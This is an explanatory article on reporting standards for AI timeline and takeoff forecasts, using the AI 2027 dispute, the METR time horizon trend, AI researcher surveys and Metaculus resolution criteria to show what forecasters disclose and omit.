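# Disclosure standards for forecasts of AI capabilities, timelines and takeoff

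## What kinds of AI forecast are there, and what would a disclosure standard ask of them?

An AI forecast is a claim about what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, when they will first reach some level of ability, or how fast they will improve after that. Academics, companies, think tanks and amateur forecasters publish such claims in journal papers, survey reports, blog posts, slide decks and market prices. A disclosure standard, or reporting standard, lists the items that a forecast's author must or should state, whatever method the author used. Clinical researchers have long had such standards for trial reports, and epidemiologists have one for outbreak forecasts. No journal, forecasting platform or government appears to have adopted one for AI forecasts.

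### Capability trends, timelines and takeoff

The simplest AI forecasts extend a measured trend. Many use the *time horizon* series from the research organisation METR. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. A post from early 2026, *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, forecasts the longest horizon any AI system would have at the end of that year. The long-run growth rate implied a little under 20 hours. Because growth might have sped up, the author raised the median to 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

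A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will first reach a stated capability or effect. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. The group defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Less than three months earlier, the forecaster among them who expected it soonest had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The evidence that changed their forecast most was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data. Its central estimate, quoted in The Indian Express'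 *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

*Takeoff* is the period of faster improvement that forecasters expect after AI reaches a stated level, and takeoff speed is how long that period lasts. METR's finding prompted a takeoff forecast within a day. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasoned that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

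Companies, governments and investors act on these forecasts. Anthropic is a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable AI models, and its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has roughly doubled the company's pace of progress. By then, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its own AI development. A forecast of when the doubling will come therefore gives the company a deadline for this security work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), recommends that governments make contingency plans with explicit triggers for reassessment. It also cites wargames from 2024 in which players' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined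 artificial general intelligence (AGI) and how much warning they thought they had. The review treats the more than $300 billion that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta spend each year on AI infrastructure as an implicit forecast, though a circular one, since the biggest spenders are often the firms with the most aggressive timelines.

### How forecasters arrive at their numbers

Expert surveys ask AI researchers for probabilities or dates. These researchers are close to the work but have no track record on AGI, and the wording of a question can affect their answers more than their knowledge does. In one 2023 survey, two similar-sounding descriptions of human-level AI produced median forecasts 69 years apart.

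Forecasting platforms and prediction markets pool many people's judgments and reward accuracy with points, as on Metaculus, or with winnings. They react to news faster than annual surveys. However, each question must eventually be settled, so a platform has to replace "AGI" with something checkable and usually narrower, which Sarma and colleagues think biases its forecasts toward earlier dates. On questions decades away, bettors' money stays locked up and a few rich participants can move prices in a thinly traded market. AI systems now make forecasts too. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, specialised systems equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but experts still rate them below the best humans on conditional questions, which ask what would happen if another event happened first.

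In the best-known compute-based model, from 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation would match the human brain, projected when developers could afford that much, and reached a median of about 2050. This method makes forecasters state their assumptions, but the result depends on quantities that nobody knows well. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and a modest change in one biological parameter can move the date by decades.

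Extrapolating a measured trend requires only a data series and a growth rate, not a theory of the brain, but the forecast depends heavily on the rate chosen. METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon doubled every 196.5 days over the whole series and every 130.8 days since 2023. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the time horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) in early 2028 at the slower rate and in mid-2027 at the faster one.

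Many influential forecasts combine methods. In its previous update, in August 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast an "Automated Coder", an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. For the three inputs to the simplest version of its model, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, estimated that AI already made engineers twice as fast, that the speedup's excess over 1 was doubling every 5 months, and that the milestone corresponded to a speedup of 20. Growing the excess from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. With the 3.6-month doubling time that surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested, it takes 15 months. The group also extrapolated from revenue and from time horizon, obtained similar dates, and took some encouragement from the agreement. That agreement deserves limited weight, because the same people chose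 the parameters for all three extrapolations and acknowledged that they might have subconsciously leaned towards their existing views. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) examined an earlier version of the model, which had 33 parameters. It found that changing just one of them, which governs whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, a sensitivity that readers cannot see from the final date alone.

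### Two meanings of takeoff

Authors who write "fast takeoff" may mean different things. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines takeoff speed by how long AI's abilities take to go from human level to far beyond it. The research group AI Impacts summarises his scale as decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses economic growth instead. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

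The same future can count as a fast takeoff on Bostrom's scale and a slow one on Christiano's. Most of the arithmetic here comes from *a slow takeoff might still look fast*. Suppose that total output is the sum of human and AI output, that human output grows 1% a year, and that AI output triples every year.

| Start of year | Human output | AI output | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 1 | 97 |
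| 1 | 97 | 4 | 101 |
| 2 | 98 | 11 | 109 |
| 3 | 99 | 33 | 132 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 5 | 101 | 300 | 401 |

World output doubles over the four years to the start of year 4, and only then doubles in one year, so Christiano would call this takeoff slow. But suppose that all the AI in the table up to that point was excellent at some tasks and useless at others. Early in year 4, a laboratory builds a system that matches people at everything, and within three days the system improves itself far beyond them. That takeoff is fast on Bostrom's scale. A takeoff could also be slow on Bostrom's scale but not by Christiano's definition, though this is less likely. A developer might spend thirty years taking its systems from human level to far beyond it without selling access, then release them into an economy still growing at its old pace, and world output might double within a year.

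Some forecasters reject the economic measure altogether, as *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* does. Others define their own start and end points. The AI Futures Project, for example, measures the time from the Automated Coder to an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. "Fast" therefore means little unless the author states what they are timing and between which two points.

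### What a date leaves out

Strictly speaking, a forecast is a claim about what will happen, while a projection is a claim about what follows if certain conditions hold. A scenario describes one possible course of events, as *AI 2027* did in 2025 with its story of AI systems taking over AI research.

The AI Futures Project's published materials had implied that its dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention. In August 2026 the authors realised that they had hardly thought about this and that some of them had assumed the dates did not allow for slowdowns. They decided that all their dates would from then on be conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. That makes the dates projections rather than forecasts, although the title of the November update puts the intelligence explosion in 2027 without qualification. The condition matters because Anthropic's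 chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for a voluntary global slowdown, with support from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

A single date also hides the shape of the probabilities behind it. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened, and the mode is the single most likely date. They coincide when the distribution is symmetrical, which AI timelines seldom are. Take an invented forecaster with these beliefs:

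| Year of arrival | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032–2040 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 15% | 22% | 12% | 10% | 8% | 18% | 15% |

The mode is 2028. The running total is 49% at the end of 2029 and passes 50% during 2030, so the median is 2030. Both dates are accurate, but headline writers will prefer the earlier one. Real timelines tend to have this long right tail. A member of the AI Futures Project explained to a reader that this is partly because growth in computing power and in the number of researchers slows further out, which spreads the remaining probability over more years.

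Whether to believe a forecast, even one given as a full distribution, depends partly on the forecaster's calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy should happen. Few AI forecasts can be checked yet. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions), AI experts and Todd had all predicted slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had predicted slightly faster progress. This check is useful, but the forecasts share one underlying trend, so their errors are far from independent. A backtest, which checks a forecasting method against past data it was not fitted to, can partly substitute for waiting.

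Readers can score a forecast only if they know its target (the exact event or quantity being forecast) and its resolution criterion (the rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the event has happened). Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), compares two recent cases. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* for 2026 ends its list of nine predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI. Benaich does grade his list every year, and scored last year's ten predictions as two right, five partly right and three wrong. An expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times what a human costs, and its median forecast was 2050. The two dates can't be compared because the first has no definition.

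Vague targets also cause false disagreements. Sarma and colleagues note that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because the first may mean a system in a laboratory and the second its spread through the economy. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists other events that people mean by "timelines", including the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than extrapolations of METR's tests imply. A forecast of a one-month time horizon is therefore a forecast of a test result, and it is a further claim that AI will be able to do a month of actual work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records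 a change to a larger set of tasks, so the forecast target should include the test's version number.

### What a rule could demand, and of whom

A rule about forecasts can govern what authors report, how they forecast, or how accurate they must be. For the November timeline, a reporting rule would require Lifland and colleagues to state their assumption of no deliberate slowdown, as they did. A rule on method might require them to model slowdowns or use at least two independent techniques. An accuracy rule would set a minimum score on past questions, but too few questions about AI timelines have been settled for anyone to apply one. Only the reporting rule is a disclosure standard. It doesn't test accuracy, so a forecast that meets it could be wrong by twenty years, and a bare claim such as "AGI 2027" would fail it even if it came true.

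The boundary is easy to cross by accident. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, proposes six things that a defensible forecast should report at a minimum:

1. the target, and the population it covers;
2. the benchmark, its version, and how the author linked it to earlier versions;
3. the exact model, tools and computing budget behind each score;
4. the observations that support the trend, and how the author handled missing ones;
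5. where the evidence comes from, and how far the sources depend on one another;
6. a backtest protocol, frozen in advance.

The first five items are disclosures. The sixth is a backtest's protocol, which only someone who has designed a backtest can report, so including it in effect requires forecasters to design one unless "none" is an acceptable answer. Authors who must keep evidence secret can still disclose that it is missing. METR, for example, stated that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and listed what it could and could not discuss.

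A disclosure list can be more or less binding. The least binding form is a voluntary norm, which authors follow because their peers expect it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes one for how AI developers report tests for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. A publisher's condition is more binding, because a journal, funder or platform refuses work that omits the items. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues to editors and funders for reporting standards in academic papers that test AI models. It estimates that the core items (the exact model version, the capability claimed, and whether the model used its reasoning mode) would fit in about two sentences. Both proposals cover current AI capabilities, not forecasts. Such standards depend on both endorsement (a journal or other body recommends or requires the list) and adherence (authors actually report the items).

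The strictest form of disclosure standard is a legal duty, with penalties for omission. Some forward-looking statements about AI already appear in legally required documents. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement describing the material risks to its business. Anthropic wrote in its registration statement, filed in the autumn of 2026, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress.

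## What did the dispute over the AI 2027 forecast show about disclosure?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research. A fictional company, OpenBrain, automates coding in March 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year. The story has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race on. The authors wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy", and they published detailed research to support their dates. Nearly a million people visited the website within a few weeks. Although the authors disclosed their models, numbers and code, many readers misunderstood the forecast and critics found serious mistakes in it.

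### What the authors published

The dispute concerned one of the supporting documents, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025). Lifland and Jurkovic worked with professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch to estimate when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". Under their definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has human research engineers. Each copy must, on average, finish the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The AI must be able to work in any researcher's area of expertise, but it doesn't need to decide which experiments are worth running.

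The AI 2027 forecast uses two models. The simpler one extends METR's time horizon trend. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could complete 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability, and assumes that this horizon initially doubles every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years of human work, while Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough.

The other model, which they preferred, begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of AI engineering tasks. It estimates when AI will match the best humans on these tasks, then adds time for AI to gain the abilities it would still lack, such as working in a codebase of half a million lines or without ready-made tests. Both models then shorten the estimated time because better AI would speed up AI research along the way. The program runs many simulations, drawing the uncertain quantities at random each time.

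Finally, the forecasters adjusted the results by judgement to produce an "all-things-considered" forecast.

| Median year for a superhuman coder (80% interval) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon model | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| RE-Bench model | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

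This last step added two or three years to Lifland's forecast, and the only explanation on the forecast page is that it allows for outside influences such as geopolitics and macroeconomics. In a separate document, *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch said it added about a year because governments might intervene, leading companies might stumble, and those companies might not prioritize a superhuman coder. The caption at the top of the forecast page, however, includes the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Readers therefore have to work out for themselves that the model rows are projections and the last row is a forecast.

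### Errors that came to light because the code was public

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique of the AI 2027 forecast. After reading both the forecast's code and its explanation, titotal found that they did not always match.

One problem was the formula for how much AI speeds up research. When titotal ran it backwards, which the forecasters had not done, it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster. titotal blamed an unjustified equation, but Lifland later found that the cause was a coding mistake. The model assumed that AI made research about 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder existed. Lifland had meant the program to interpolate the gain above 1, which grows from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway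 there, the gain is the square root of 0.1 × 7.5, or 0.87, so research runs 1.87 times as fast. The program instead interpolated the whole multiplier, which gives the square root of 1.1 × 8.5, or 3.06. Fixing this alone moved the model's median about nine months later.

No list of required disclosures would have revealed this error, because the authors didn't know about it. Readers found its symptoms because they could run the program.

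The treatment of RE-Bench was harder to classify. The authors showed an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores, which predicted that AI would match the best humans in 2026. titotal found that the code did not contain this curve and instead used dates the forecasters had entered themselves, with 80% ranges from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. titotal first accused them of leaving these numbers out of the explanation, then withdrew the charge because a table on the page listed them. titotal still thought the page gave the false impression that the curve determined the result. The authors agreed that they had been unclear and added a sentence saying that the curve had informed their dates but did not determine them.

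The AI 2027 forecasters defended the practice of adjusting, arguing that the curve left out some of their uncertainty and that nobody had reported a new top score in early 2025. titotal also objected that they had guessed the curve's upper limit. When a program chose the limit instead, the curve suggested that scores had almost stopped rising. The forecasters replied that this fit put the limit at about 0.5, which made no sense when known solutions already scored 1.0.

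The authors had offered a bounty for corrections, and they paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. After these corrections and a few of the authors' own, Lifland's median in the time horizon model moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors had first replied that the critique would not move their overall median significantly, but they later edited the reply to say that it might.

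### Disagreements about judgement

A quantity grows exponentially when every doubling takes the same time, and superexponentially, or faster than exponentially, when the doublings get shorter. Many curves fit the second description. Lifland and Jurkovic chose one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05 and the next about 3.6. Infinitely many of these doublings add up to 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029, even before the model adds any speedup from AI research. Lifland gave this kind of growth a 45% probability and Jurkovic 40%.

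The 45-month limit does not depend on the starting horizon. When a Reddit user changed that horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. titotal thought a model with this property needed strong evidence, and found very little. The forecast had given no equation, no reason for choosing 10%, and no uncertainty around that figure. titotal also thought 11 data points were too few to support a model with so many adjustable parameters, since very different curves fit the same points.

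titotal also went through the authors' arguments for superexponential growth:

- **Release delays.** The authors had noted that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this makes progress look faster than it is, because older models had been finished long before the public saw them. The authors accepted this and deleted the argument.
- **Recent speed.** METR had measured faster doublings since 2024. titotal replied that this could be a one-off gain or a new, steady exponential. The authors later agreed that it was weak evidence and said that they relied on conceptual arguments.
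- **Longer tasks.** The authors thought that moving from one-month to two-month tasks takes less new skill than moving from one day to two. titotal suspected that the opposite might hold for AI, because its training data contain far more examples of short tasks.

In a longer reply late in 2025, the authors conceded that their original case was underdeveloped, but said they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. Their main argument was that an AI better than humans at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, the trend must eventually grow faster than any exponential. They also argued that very long tasks depend mostly on planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes, and that because these skills carry over between tasks, progress on long tasks should be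 faster.

On the nanosecond experiment, they argued that the doubling time depends on how capable AI is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time.

titotal had already questioned what could cause such late doublings. On the authors' curve, AI would go from tasks worth a thousand years of work to tasks worth ten thousand in about five weeks. In that time, a company's computing power, data and staff would hardly change. The argument from infinite horizons doesn't answer this, because it shows that growth must speed up eventually, not that it will do so by 2027 or at 10% per doubling. The authors admitted that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. After the bug fix, it matched past time horizons much better, but they said this was partly luck, since they had not tested it before publication.

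The forecasters had already disclosed the curve, its probability and their reasons. More disclosure could have added a range for the 10% figure, which Lifland did in an update in May 2025, but the two sides would still have disagreed about how AI improves. They also disagreed about how much to model. titotal preferred a simple curve to a complicated one with little data behind it. The forecasters answered that they would have to guess the effect of any factor they left out, and that readers can at least see a guess when it is inside a model. They eventually gave this part of the forecast less weight. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the dispute over superexponential growth among the weaknesses of time horizon forecasts, and puts more weight on how much AI speeds up programmers.

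### Problems that a disclosure rule would have prevented

The clearest case was a graph on the scenario's website, in a panel explaining why the authors expected a superhuman coder in early 2027. A smooth curve rose through the time horizons of past models and on into 2027. The curve did not come from the published model, though readers could easily assume it did. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. The graph also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which titotal said made the curve look better. The authors said those models' time horizons were too short to mean much.

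Lifland explained that he and his colleagues wanted the graph to show roughly the path that AI takes in the scenario, not their median forecast. They chose a curve that reached a superhuman coder at about the right date, and raised the 10% to 15% as a crude stand-in for the effect of AI on research. Lifland had planned to use a typical path from the real model, but ran out of time before the launch. He said that he should have prioritized this or labelled the graph clearly. Nobody compared the curve with the model before publication, and it turned out to lie at the very edge of the simulated paths that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027.

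This mattered because Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, another of the scenario's authors, later plotted new AI models on versions of the graph and said the results seemed to support their prediction. titotal objected that agreement with an unrelated curve is no evidence for the model. The authors accepted that they should have used the model or labelled the graph, but thought titotal exaggerated the harm. They said they had never claimed in the caption that the curve came from the model, and that most people who saw it on social media had never heard of the model. They added that a typical path from the model ran lower in 2025, so the new results would have landed above it and looked like stronger evidence for fast progress. That is a fair point about speed but, as they acknowledged, it doesn't show that growth was superexponential.

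Months later they found another mistake in the graph. The program had made each doubling of the logarithm of the time horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the time horizon itself. A rule requiring authors to state which model and settings produced each graph would have caught the mislabelling, though not this bug.

Such a rule might also have helped with the model's "exponential" case. The authors applied the speedup from AI research to every case, so this one was superexponential in calendar time too. They said they had meant exponential growth before that speedup, and added this clarification to the page. A requirement to date and announce revisions would have covered Lifland's May update, which went onto the website in June without an announcement, an omission for which he apologised. Many edits to the page since then have been dated.

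Lifland also conceded that the page had no prominent statement of how far the forecast depended on intuitive choices. He hesitated to add a warning because he feared many readers would then dismiss a forecast he considered informative, and he admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. A disclaimer added in December 2025 states that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Forecasters who want to be taken seriously have a reason to omit such a disclaimer, even when they are otherwise as open as Lifland was.

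### What readers took 2027 to mean

The scenario's date was not the authors' median at publication. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that the median had moved later by the time they finished, but the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, published for the launch, reported that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028, but that the authors kept 2027 because it was still his mode and "because it would be annoying to change".

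As Kokotajlo later pointed out, the website's first footnote disclosed that the authors' medians were somewhat later than the scenario, which was closer to their mode. But few people read footnotes, and not every edition had this one. In the PDF, the first footnote is about people's reluctance to let AI agents buy things for them, and Kokotajlo and colleagues warn in the introduction that "much of this is guesswork" without mentioning their medians. In November 2025, the authors put a note about the mode and median on the website's front page.

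By then, their estimates had moved. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the two main forecasters' medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
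| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both old models with a new one. *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted that full automation of coding would come about three to five years later than the old model had, in significant part because the group now expected less help from AI research tools before that point. The group also replaced the superhuman coder with the Automated Coder, a somewhat easier milestone, so the old and new dates don't refer to quite the same event.

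Newspapers reported these changes as a much bigger retreat than they were. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"), a Romanian account of The Guardian's story, said the authors had moved their forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and now expected superintelligence in 2034. The article mentioned that 2027 had been the "most likely" date and that other members of the team expected it later, but it still measured the change from 2027. Kokotajlo's AGI median had moved by less than three years since AI 2027 was published.

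The AI Futures Project objected that several newspapers had compared its old mode with new results based on median settings. Some had also attributed the date on the new model's website to Kokotajlo, although the site used Lifland's settings by default, as stated in its top left corner. The group changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings and accepted part of the blame, because it had not prominently reported its old medians or its new mode. To prevent this confusion, the group needed to print the median, the mode and the exact milestone next to the headline date. Disclosing them elsewhere in the document would not have been enough.

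In 2026 the estimates became earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the figure to about 75% in July, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at roughly 70–90% in August. The authors calculated that at 75% the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Lifland also judged that the purely subjective part of his 2025 forecast had held up better than the model. His all-things-considered median for a superhuman coder had been 2030, and the model's had been December 2028.

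## How much of the evidence behind AI forecasts can a reader check?

titotal found the faults in the AI 2027 forecast because its authors had published their code. Most people who quote a date for human-level AI rely on evidence that somebody else collected, such as a survey, a forecasting platform's median or METR's time horizon series. The collectors usually document this evidence well, but the documentation tends to disappear when others quote the result. Some of the newest evidence belongs to AI companies, and outsiders cannot see it at all.

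### One survey, two dates

The two survey dates 69 years apart come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). In October 2023 the researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They got replies from 2,778 of 18,459 working addresses, or 15%. The invitation described the topic only vaguely, so that people worried about AI risk would not be much more likely than others to take part. It also offered $50, because payment had brought in more replies in a pilot.

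The researchers assigned questions at random. One group of 1,714 people estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 people estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines can do the same for every occupation. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would be feasible by 2047 and full automation of labor by 2116.

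A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the forecast dates for the two should nearly coincide. Grace and colleagues do not know why they don't, but they print both questions, so readers can see several differences in wording. Only the task question includes the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption", so people who expected a war or an economic collapse could allow for it only in the occupations date. The occupations group also first had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may well lead people to give a later date than thinking about "tasks" in general. After test interviews, Grace and colleagues also suspected that some people count physical work only when they think of occupations, or give the date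 when employers will actually replace their staff, despite instructions not to.

Forecasts also depend on the form in which people are asked to answer. Half the respondents gave the probability of each event within 10, 20 and 40 or 50 years, and the others gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. For high-level machine intelligence, those who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. The published estimate of 2047 weights both groups equally because nobody knows which form is more accurate. A plausible reason for the gap is that people who must name the year when an event becomes 90% likely have more or less accepted that it will happen, whereas people asked for a probability can easily write zero.

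The researchers then had to combine thousands of answers into one date. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers to estimate that person's probability for every year, then averaged the probabilities year by year. The average reaches 50% in 2047, which is not the same as the typical respondent's answer. For example, if three people put the chance of an event by 2050 at 90%, 10% and 5%, the average is 35%, although the middle person said 10%.

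In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the same data by pooling the two questions and using the median probability for each year instead of the average, and got 2073. The gap between 2047 and 2073 shows how far a defensible choice can move the date, but 2073 isn't a correction, since Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better. Adamczewski also found that the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere between 1% and 60%. On occupations, the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near certainty, so few respondents hold the even odds that the combined curve gives for the early 2100s.

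Grace and colleagues disclose enough for readers to find out most of this. They publish the questions, the anonymised answers and the names of their funders. They explain how they cleaned the data, for example by entering "never" as 100 million years. They also acknowledge that the task question offers 40 years where the others offer 50 because of an old mistake, which they kept so that the surveys would stay comparable. Their code was less useful. Adamczewski found that anyone repeating the analysis had to run a set of notebooks by hand in an undocumented order, and so rewrote it. The new code and the curves it fits are public, but Adamczewski keeps the details of the curve-fitting method private.

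The researchers cannot disclose the opinions of the 85% who didn't reply. For AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace compared people who answered with people who did not. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate. People who did their first degree in Asia took part at 84% of the average rate, and they expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than the others, so a fuller sample would probably give a slightly earlier date. This comparison can show differences between groups, but not whether people who declined think differently from similar people who accepted.

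Readers who learn about the survey from other articles see much less. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited it. Six gave only the task date, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither. PYMNTS's headline, *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, also gives only the task date, though the article mentions that the survey asked about full automation of labor.

AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, ran it again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) ("It's not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid"), a Hungarian news report, the task date moved to 2042 and the occupations date to 2098. The response rate fell to 10%. The AI Impacts researchers think that staff of frontier developers are probably under-represented, because their companies now publish less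 at the conferences from which the survey draws its sample. The answers were also more than 18 months old on publication, so the 2042 date doesn't take into account AI progress since the survey and may not match what AI researchers think in late 2026.

The same abbreviation can also stand for different targets. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses HLMI for machines that do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is a much easier target than doing every task better and more cheaply. With an even looser definition, whether AI has already reached the target is almost a matter of opinion. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as AI that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra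 celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% answered that it already exists.

Organisations sometimes misquote their own forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of the panelists would say, in 2030, that events had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% probability of rapid progress. These claims differ because every panelist could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", and therefore certain that most would not. The institute's report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), prints its questions in an appendix, so readers could compare the claim with the wording. The institute restored the original wording after titotal and others objected, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*.

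### What a Metaculus date refers to

Metaculus prints the full resolution criteria on each question's page. Its best-known question about AGI asks when the first general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. A single system must do four things:

- pass for human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to catch it out, and who can send it images and audio;
- assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, when connected to suitable robotic hardware;
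- average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject;
- solve 90% of the interview-level problems in a set of programming exercises at the first attempt.

The four criteria in Metaculus's AGI question are fairly precise, but they don't match what most readers understand by a headline about AGI. A system could meet all four and still be unable to hold an ordinary job for a month, while one that could run a company's accounts, legal work and software development would fail if it couldn't build the model car. A system that a company keeps secret doesn't count until somebody announces it. A separate Metaculus question, about "weakly general" AI, has easier criteria, including a school mathematics exam and an old Atari game, so two people can quote "Metaculus on AGI" and give different dates.

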